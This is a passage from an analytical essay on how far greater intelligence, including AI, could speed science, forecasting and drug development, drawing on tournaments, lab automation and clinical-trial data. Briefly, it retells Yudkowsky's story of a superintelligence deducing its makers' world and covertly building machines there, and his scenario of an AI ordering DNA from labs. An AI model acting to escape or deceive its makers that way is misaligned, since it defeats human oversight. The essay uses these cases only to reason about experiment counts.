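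This claim is about the worst case, so a method could still solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or find a nearly perfect answer to all of them. Researchers have found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest. They have also found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from closing that gap. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not worst cases.

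Hard computation is therefore usually a weak objection to the value of intelligence. It is a stronger objection where only the exact answer counts, as in encryption, where a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. Cryptographers also choose problems that are hard in the typical case as well as the worst case.

The hardness of a computation is usually an assumption, and a better idea could overturn it. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency described discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Anthropic had just announced a method that quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them. The threat is still largely hypothetical, and the agency and two other US government bodies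 also said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread danger. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Still, the episode is a reason to be wary of assuming that today's hard problems will always be hard.

### Two arguments that intelligence saturates

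In a series of posts in March 2026, François Chollet conjectured that intelligence in general is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He thinks people wrongly picture it as a quantity like height, which can always increase. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that individual people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can already get most of those benefits from external tools.

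Some upper bound on intelligence probably exists, since no reasoner can extract more information from data than the data contain. Chollet's claim that people are already close to it is harder to defend. Even if they are, a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to a long task. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent. Real workers check and correct their steps, which narrows the difference, but reasoning close to the upper bound may still not be good enough for some tasks.

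The neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu make a different argument, that more intelligence helps less and less with any given task. They call this "intelligence saturation". In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they imagine a baseball batter with an infinitely capable brain, who still misses some balls because they are out of reach or too fast for a human body.

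The batter's problem is a case of complements, like the air force with too few planes, rather than irreducible error. A batter with a perfect brain could predict exactly where the ball will go and still be unable to reach it. Körding and Marinescu's argument could therefore be right even if Chollet is wrong and minds can get much better.

They apply it by dividing the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely by processing information, and a physical sector, which covers work that requires a body, being there in person or handling objects. For example, AI may write perfect lesson plans, but pupils still benefit from having a teacher in the room. If physical capacity is fixed, the returns to intelligence eventually level off, and if it grows slowly, it limits the growth of the whole economy.

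In the same model, under some assumptions, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence work and people move into physical jobs. Cheap intelligence raises wages by making physical work more valuable, but the influx of workers lowers wages because they have to share a limited stock of equipment. Körding and Marinescu call this a possibility rather than a prediction. The result depends on how easily intelligence output can replace physical output, which they think economists could and should measure. Depending on the settings, their model can produce an economic singularity or almost no effect, and the settings they find most realistic give something in between.

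The workaround argument applies here too, because physical capacity need not stay fixed. Although a batter can't grow longer arms by being cleverer, a cleverer engineer can design a machine that reaches further.

### The forecasting test

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a claim about saturation that tournaments can test. They think AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world thinking tasks, because in many others the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. (They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.)

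Scott Alexander, a blogger who generally disagrees with the pair, wrote that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he proposed it as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, that level may be special. If it keeps improving, people should expect AI to pass the best humans in other skills too.

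In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast public events. Over the summer, hundreds of entrants forecast events such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. They earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. AI systems came first, second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported, whereas humans had taken the top two places in the spring Cup. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning system alone and estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

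The Cup is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, they compete as individuals, and luck matters a lot in a contest with about fifty questions. Metaculus runs a better test, called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and the ten best AI systems (the "bots") answer the same questions without the bots seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines each side's answers into one team forecast, usually by taking the median. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question in each season, where zero means a tie and a negative score means that the Pros won:

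| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to show that they were better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Metaculus found that in spring the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions the teams shared, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros did better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

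Another comparison gives a similar result but has more problems. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with forecasts on newer questions.

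Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better. It also asked whether the AI systems are forecasting at all or mainly copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given. Those forecasters include the superforecasters as well as the AI systems, so the result doesn't show that people are better.

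Live tournaments are also more trustworthy than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, warns that information about the answers can leak into such tests. That makes FutureEval the best evidence here. Its 2026 results are too close to show which side is better, but they don't prove that the two are equally good. So far, the results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although AI has closed nearly all of a gap that was large in mid-2025.

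Their explanation has less support than their prediction. A close result doesn't show that either side is near the limit of what anyone could know, because these tournaments only compare forecasters with one another. Other results suggest that ordinary human forecasting could be improved. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only regular forecasters might have set the limit far too low. Combining forecasts also helps. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Part of that difference could be luck, but any error that combining forecasts does remove was not irreducible.

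The tournaments also don't cover every kind of forecast that people need. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on Alexander's blog, AI systems did significantly worse when tested on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran those tests about a year before the post. AI systems' ability to forecast decades ahead is almost untested. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

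The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can replay a game from the same position many times and see how often each outcome occurs. The same method could directly measure irreducible error in the game. If an outcome follows from a position in 70 per cent of replays, the researchers know p in the Brier formula and can calculate how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable. Nobody can do this for political events such as elections, because each happens only once.

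### Regularities that people can't use

Noah Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds, but argues that AI could still open up new kinds of science. He suggests that some regularities may fall between simple laws and hopeless chaos. These "cloud laws", as he calls them, would be too complex for a person to grasp or explain, but a machine could use them. His main example is language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can fully explain how. Smith speculates that parts of economics, politics, plasma physics and turbulence might work the same way.

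This is a good reply to the claim that groups of people with ordinary tools can do nearly everything a better mind could. People have to compress what they know into words before they can share it, and in doing so they may lose a pattern spread across millions of measurements. But language is a favourable example, because people have written an enormous amount of it and use it well without knowing the rules. Economists, by contrast, have only a few dozen major recessions to learn from, and people may change their behaviour once they hear a prediction. GraphCast fits Smith's description better. It forecasts the weather from patterns in past data, without anyone programming in the equations of physics, though it has still not removed the limit that chaos sets on forecasts.

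### Speed and copies

Even if no mind could make better forecasts than the best humans do now, AI could make the same forecasts faster and in far greater numbers. According to Hindustan Times, human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to make it, while the AI company FutureSearch needs about ten minutes and a few dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes AI's main advantage to this speed and capacity. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

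Extra copies help most when there are more questions to answer, and do much less to make any one answer more accurate. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best alone, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. Even identical copies of the best bot would tend to make the same mistakes.

The supply of questions worth betting on can also run out. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by betting on the prediction market Kalshi, where an AI system can watch hundreds of questions at once. When Alexander asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the developer said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money and his system had already taken most of it.

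## How far reasoning can replace experiments

Forecasters can use only the information that exists, but scientists can create more by running experiments. Experiments take time, so how quickly a better reasoner could advance much of science depends on how many experiments it would still need.

### Learning more from the same data

Yudkowsky argued that the number of observations needed could be very small in "That Alien Message" (2008), a short story in which humans stand for a superintelligent AI and aliens for its makers. The average human IQ in the story is 140 by today's standards. One day, stars across the galaxy start to brighten and dim, one a second, in what looks like a code. The first batch lasts a month and a half and contains about four million bits, and the next comes ten years later. Each batch turns out to be a single frame of a film, sent by beings for whom ten years is barely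 a moment. Humanity uses the time to deduce the aliens' physics and psychology, talks its way onto their internet and builds machines in their world before they suspect anything.

The story amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a limit to what anyone can learn from given data, but human scientists fall far short of it.
2. A superintelligence would get much closer to the limit.
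3. It would therefore need far fewer observations than people did.

In Yudkowsky's boldest example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

The first premise is probably true. A yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Starting from a billion equally likely hypotheses, a reasoner who rules out half each time needs 30 observations, while one who rules out a quarter needs 72. Scientists also often overlook uses for what they already know. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. He thinks such breakthroughs now come about once a year, and could come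 ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. But some of those 25 years went on necessary experiments, since biologists only showed in 2007 that CRISPR works as an immune system.

The conclusion is harder to defend, because the observations have to be of the right kind. Bayes' rule shows why. For two theories A and B:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

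If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however good the reasoner is.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal objects that the video of the falling apple can't single out Newton's theory of gravity. In that theory, apples attract each other as well as falling to the ground, but the attraction between two 100-gram apples hanging half a metre apart moves them only about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. The video therefore fits Newton's theory no better than it fits a theory in which the ground pulls on everything equally, or one in which the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in 1798, but he needed balls of about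 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

When several theories fit the data equally well, an ideal reasoner prefers the simplest. titotal thinks this preference would count against Newton's theory of gravity, which requires an enormous mass somewhere out of view, and even more against general relativity.

Yudkowsky's story has the same difficulty. After the first frame, the scientists spend ten years with two leading theories, one about objects in five-dimensional space and one about a grid of cells that follow simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second frame settle the matter. Later, the humans learn a lot from the aliens' physics papers, which report the aliens' experiments. Amodei's particle physicists are like the scientists before the second frame, with several theories that fit every measurement their accelerators can make. A cleverer physicist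 might think of another such theory but still be unable to rule any out.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that existing data often contain the answer. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained the difference. A careful thinker could therefore have accepted the theory before astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

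This is a good example, but Einstein's route to general relativity also shows the risk of reasoning without a test. In 1911 he predicted only about half the correct bending of starlight by the Sun. He found the right value through further reasoning, before anyone had measured it, but he could check his new theory against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tracked through telescopes for generations.

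titotal accepts that no real AI would be limited to a few frames of an apple. It would start with the whole scientific literature, so what matters is how many unnoticed answers that literature contains. This must vary a lot between fields. Astronomers before Einstein had a precise measurement that no accepted theory explained, whereas particle physicists today are short of such measurements.

### Getting it right the first time

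If a superintelligence needed very few experiments, it might get a new physical technology to work at the first attempt. In Yudkowsky's scenario of molecular machines, an AI sends DNA sequences to ordinary laboratories, and the products have to work at or close to the first attempt. Sceptics answer that nobody understands the parts of such machines well enough. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works first time, but only because manufacturers have already measured how every chip on it behaves, and nobody has done the same for the parts of molecular machines.

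Yudkowsky answers that a designer can choose parts that are easy to predict. Finding a few proteins that fold predictably is easier than predicting how any given protein will fold, but the designer still has to know which predictions to trust.

johnswentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, describe a workshop exercise that tests this skill. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car track and off the end, and participants have to decide where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They can measure whatever they like and test parts of the run, for example by stopping the ball at the bottom of the track, but they get only one full run. Only about 5 to 15 per cent succeed, and about half of those are lucky.

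Many participants calculated the ball's speed from textbook physics, which is hard to do correctly for a flexible track. The ball lands in the same place every time, so chance isn't the obstacle. The best participants realised they couldn't calculate the speed reliably and estimated it from a video instead. This approach succeeded about half the time, although there were only about four such cases.

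Some very complicated devices, such as the first nuclear bomb in 1945, have worked at the first full attempt after many partial tests. But the American Castle Bravo test in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Its designers were among the best physicists in the world and had already built working bombs, but they had overlooked an important nuclear reaction.

Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management tells a similar story about aircraft in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He scaled up a design that had worked in small models, and the full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel before they flew.

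A superintelligence might therefore succeed at its first full run much more often than people do. To succeed without any physical tests, it would need to predict every important part of the design from what people already know. That is much less likely for a new technology. Partial tests would take time, though perhaps far less than repeated full attempts.

### How long one test takes

The delay depends on the kind of test. The times below are rough, but the differences between them are so large that the exact values hardly matter:

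| Test | Assumed time for one result | Results in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof by computer | 1 minute | 525,600 |
| Compiling and testing a program | 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| Ordering a new protein and measuring it | 2 weeks | 26 |
| Breeding a mouse and raising it to adulthood | 3 months | 4 |

Thinking a million times faster doesn't change the last column if the tests set the pace. However, researchers can learn much more from some tests than from others. A thief trying to open a lock with three dials of ten digits each may have to try nearly all 1,000 combinations, however clever he is, if the only feedback is whether the lock opens. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 30 tries, so a clever thief would look for a way to hear the clicks.

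In *failure mode can be understood as trying to aristotle the problem*, the forum writer Quinn suggests a way to make the limits of reasoning precise. (To "aristotle" a problem is to try to solve it without experiments.) Quinn considers scenarios in which a superintelligence masters nanotechnology overnight. That would require enough information to pass between the system's sensors, which observe the world, and its actuators, which change it. Quinn asks whether computer science could supply a lower bound on the number of these exchanges. Such a bound, if anyone could calculate it, would give the minimum number of experiments each discipline needs, however intelligent the system is.

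Mathematical proofs require no experiments, and AI has made rapid progress in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch had by then corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the increase.

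OpenAI also claimed in September that its models had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind that claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so they are unconfirmed until mathematicians check them.

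Checking a proof can itself be a bottleneck, because human referees may need months for a long one. A computer can check a Lean proof far faster, although people still have to make sure the formal statement matches what they think it means.

Mukunda argues that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. He infers that its power is unlikely to keep growing, since AI will solve those problems first and leave the ones where intelligence helps less. The first claim seems right, but the inference assumes that slow feedback stays slow, and for some problems it gets faster.

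### What has happened in laboratories

Protein structure is the best example of a slow problem that became fast. Measuring one structure can take a biologist months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that measured structures covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins after decades of work, while AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58 per cent. AlphaFold's public database has since grown to more than 214 million predicted structures, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*.

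AlphaFold could replace many experiments because it was trained on the results of earlier ones. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971 with seven proteins, according to *Protein Data Bank*. It held more than 170,000 structures when DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold 2, according to *Structural biology*. Repeating all the measurements in the archive would cost about $19 billion, according to an estimate cited in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

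Both sides can claim some support from AlphaFold. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be able to solve protein folding. Some people doubted this, but AlphaFold, a specialised program far short of superintelligence, later largely solved it for natural proteins. However, *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* points out that AlphaFold didn't have to deal with the hardest cases. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) also describes how biologists still check AlphaFold's predictions by experiment, although the predictions help them measure new structures faster.

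Few fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank. Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, could help create more such archives. The best-known claim about these laboratories came from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

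Leeman and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in most of the claimed successes the robots had probably made a known compound, in which two elements share the same positions in the crystal, instead of the predicted one, in which each element has its own. The software that analysed the X-ray measurements couldn't reliably distinguish the two. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did work quickly, but the dispute was about whether the measurements could separate two explanations, as it was with titotal's apples.

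Later projects had more modest aims. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a self-driving laboratory that continuously varies the chemicals flowing through it and takes a measurement every half second, without waiting for each reaction to finish. The group reported that this produced at least ten times as much data as the usual method. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, so most of the tests ran in parallel. The companies were describing their own work, which they had tested on a single protein.

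It can be hard to tell what reasoning contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the experimental work came before Claude's contribution, and the case is weak evidence that AI can do without such work. Claude might still have made a connection that the group had missed, but we can't tell from the announcement alone.

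The people carrying out an experiment can also be the bottleneck. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them a series of laboratory tasks. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use AI models from mid-2025. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core series of tasks. This was 5.2 per cent in the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group (about five), a difference that was not statistically significant.

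This is good evidence against a very large effect, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if AI help more than tripled the completion rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant either. The trial tested whether advice can make up for a lack of practical skill. It doesn't show how much AI could help experienced scientists choose their experiments, or how much newer models would help novices.

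### How reasoning saves experiments

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely. Testing them one at a time takes about half a million tests on average, but if each test rules out half of the remaining explanations, 20 are enough. This requires that such tests exist and that the true explanation is on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a reasoner can sometimes skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Engineers did this with an early GPS satellite, which could run its clock with or without the correction that Einstein's theory requires. This is practical only when there are few possible answers and preparing for all of them takes little money or effort.

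Simulation can replace a test if people know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to apply them. AI systems can already learn to control some robots by training only in simulation. Chemistry is harder, even though physicists have extremely accurate equations for molecules. With one of the most accurate standard methods, doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the computation by about 128, so a computer a million times faster could handle molecules only about seven times as large. Faster methods can handle much larger molecules, but their errors are sometimes bigger than the energy differences that decide what a molecule will do. A very capable AI might well find better algorithms, but someone would still have to compare the results with real measurements before relying on them for an unfamiliar kind of molecule.

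Running tests in parallel saves time, and careful design can also reduce the number of tests. For example, if one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, ten tests run at once can identify it. Each sample is given a different ten-digit binary number, and each test uses a mixture of all the samples with a 1 in a particular position. A mixture tests positive only if it includes the contaminated sample, so the ten results give that sample's number. This method requires that only one sample is contaminated and that the test still works on mixtures. Parallel tests help much less when the result of one experiment determines which experiment to do next. Steps that must happen in order also limit the time saved, since breeding four generations of mice takes four times as long as breeding one, even with unlimited robots.

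New instruments can make tests faster. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years. It finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. But they had already spent over a decade on the project, and much of the improvement came from machines that people had to design and build. A faster test also has to measure the right thing. Cells in a dish respond sooner than a patient does, but researchers have to compare the two to learn whether the cells predict the patient's response, and for a new drug that usually requires a clinical trial.

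## Waiting time in the development of medicines

A company developing a drug usually has to finish one stage before it can start the next. Serial time is the waiting time in steps that must happen one after another. It sets a minimum for how long one project takes, but it doesn't limit how many projects companies can run at once. If a drug takes ten years to develop and companies start twice as many projects each year, twice as many drugs will eventually reach patients each year, but each will still take ten years. Better thinking could therefore lead to many more medicines without making any one of them available much sooner.

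### From target to approval

Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and for a molecule that acts on it. They test promising molecules in animals and then in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator then reviews the results.

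The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The average discovery time comes from IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy. The times for animal tests and review are rough.

| Stage | Typical time | People tested | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | None | Very few |
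| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | None | A minority |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 20 to 100 | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | Up to several hundred | 33% |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 300 to 3,000 | 25–30% |
| Review | 8 to 12 months | None | Most |

Multiplying the three trial percentages gives a success rate of about 6 per cent, which is probably too low. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve about 12 per cent of candidates. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, gives about 10 per cent. Her *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts the average Phase 3 success rate at 57.8 per cent. Replacing the FDA's Phase 3 figure with this one raises the success rate across all three phases to about 13 per cent.

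Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The cost estimate comes from a 2014 analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which included spending on failed drugs in the cost of successful ones. Nearly half of the $2.6 billion is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Teslo estimates that trials alone take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug.

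### Faster discovery or better candidates

A drug might need 4.5 years of discovery, 1.5 years of animal tests, seven years of trials and a year of review, or 14 years in all. If AI made discovery instantaneous, development would still take 9.5 years, which is about 1.5 times as fast. If AI also made the animal tests unnecessary, it would take eight years.

Suppose that every stage takes as long as it does today but AI finds better candidates. Of 100 drugs that enter trials today, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and 13 succeed. If AI raised the pass rate to 80 per cent in every phase, 51 would succeed, nearly four times as many. The first of these extra drugs would still reach patients about eight years after entering trials.

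This calculation assumes that companies can pay for enough trials and find enough patients. Because better candidates get further, the number of Phase 3 trials, usually the most expensive kind, would rise from 23 to 64. If companies could still run only 23, the number of successful drugs would rise from 13 to about 18.

Long trials seem to hold back new drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile, even though animal tests predict the drugs' effects well. Researchers can test drugs on female rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict the effect in women so well that 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet Teslo found only two candidates left in late-stage development. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, and so few people break a bone in any one year that a trial needs 10,000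 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The length of the trials may not be the whole explanation, because cheap older drugs probably put investors off too.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

In an emergency, drug developers can remove much of the usual delay. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Two days later, the company Moderna and US government scientists had settled the design of a vaccine. The FDA authorised it for emergency use 340 days after that:

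| Period in 2020 | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Making and checking the first batch |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Early trials of safety and dose |
| 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Phase 3 trial with about 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | FDA review |

A perfect designer would have saved two days. Most of the time actually saved came from running steps in parallel. Scientists ran animal studies alongside the first human trial, and Moderna started each phase before the previous one had finished. Manufacturers began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the US government took on much of the financial risk. The two-day design also relied on years of earlier experiments on mRNA and related coronaviruses.

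The Phase 3 trial couldn't produce a result until enough volunteers had caught the virus. By the final analysis, 196 had fallen ill, 185 of whom had received the placebo. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed much more time or many more volunteers.

Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months, which is right counting from the first injection, and that they should arguably have taken about two. But volunteers received their two doses four weeks apart, and researchers only counted infections from two weeks after the second, so they couldn't have started measuring protection until six weeks in. Finishing in two months would have required regulators to accept antibody levels as proof or let researchers infect volunteers deliberately. Biology accounts for some of the eleven months, and the standard of proof for much of the rest.

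### Teslo's case that intelligence is not the main bottleneck

The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research has fallen for decades, even though the science has improved greatly. This trend is called Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law of ever-better computer chips. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, treats scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence and concludes that more intelligence alone does not produce more medicines.

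Eroom's law is good evidence that better tools haven't been enough to stop the decline in new drugs per dollar. The tools may still have had a large effect, since the decline might have been steeper without them. Companies may have found the easiest drugs first, and a new drug often has to compete with good existing ones. Teslo also notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade. She gives two reasons: genetics has helped companies choose better targets, and more research now goes into cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence. The first reason supports Amodei, since it means that better understanding led to more drugs per dollar.

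Her next example is "baby KJ", an infant whose life doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. The scientists behind it know enough biology to make such therapies for other children, but they can't easily do so because manufacturing costs too much, partly because of what regulators require. A cleverer engineer might still find a cheaper way to manufacture them.

China is a partial test of whether faster trials matter. Teslo says Chinese companies now account for more than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. In 2018 Chinese regulators limited reviews of trial applications to 60 working days, and in 2024 they cut the limit to 30 in pilot cities, according to *China Pharma*. For some early trials, hospital ethics committees set their own standards for manufacturing and animal tests, as ChinaTalk's *Clinical Trial Abundance, Made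 in China* describes. But the biggest reason China's early trials are fast is that they recruit patients faster, according to BioCentury's *Speed of China's early clinical trials raises bar for Western biotechs* (2025). China also gained experienced scientists and a lot of investment over the same period, so its success doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

Teslo's obstacles are partly biological and partly the result of rules or organisation:

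| Obstacle | What biology requires | What people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting human trials | Some evidence that the drug is not poisonous | Whether a regulator must review the trial as well as an ethics committee |
| Recruiting patients | Enough people with the disease | How many hospitals take part, and how much paperwork they face |
| Proving benefit in slow diseases | Years before fractures, organ failure or death | Which earlier measurements count as proof |
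| Repeating a one-child therapy | A new version for each child's mutation | How much testing each new version needs |

Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there begin treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States. This saves time before Phase 1 but doesn't shorten the later trials that show whether a drug works.

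Accepting earlier measurements as proof that a medicine works would save the most time. These measurements, called surrogate endpoints, predict a later benefit. For example, a trial can measure bone density instead of waiting to count fractures. Surrogates also increase research investment, by an estimated 7 to 23 per cent for each year cut from the time to market, according to a 2015 study that Teslo cites. But persuading regulators to accept a new surrogate is slow. Researchers spent 12 years making the case for bone density, a delay that Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process.

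A surrogate can also fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers the blood level of a particle that carries cholesterol, but the company said in September 2026 that the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial. A regulator that had accepted the blood level as proof might have approved a drug that didn't help. The wait in that trial was therefore useful, and changing the rule would not have removed the need for it. Researchers would need to understand the disease much better before they could safely skip the wait.

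### Amodei's case for a compressed century

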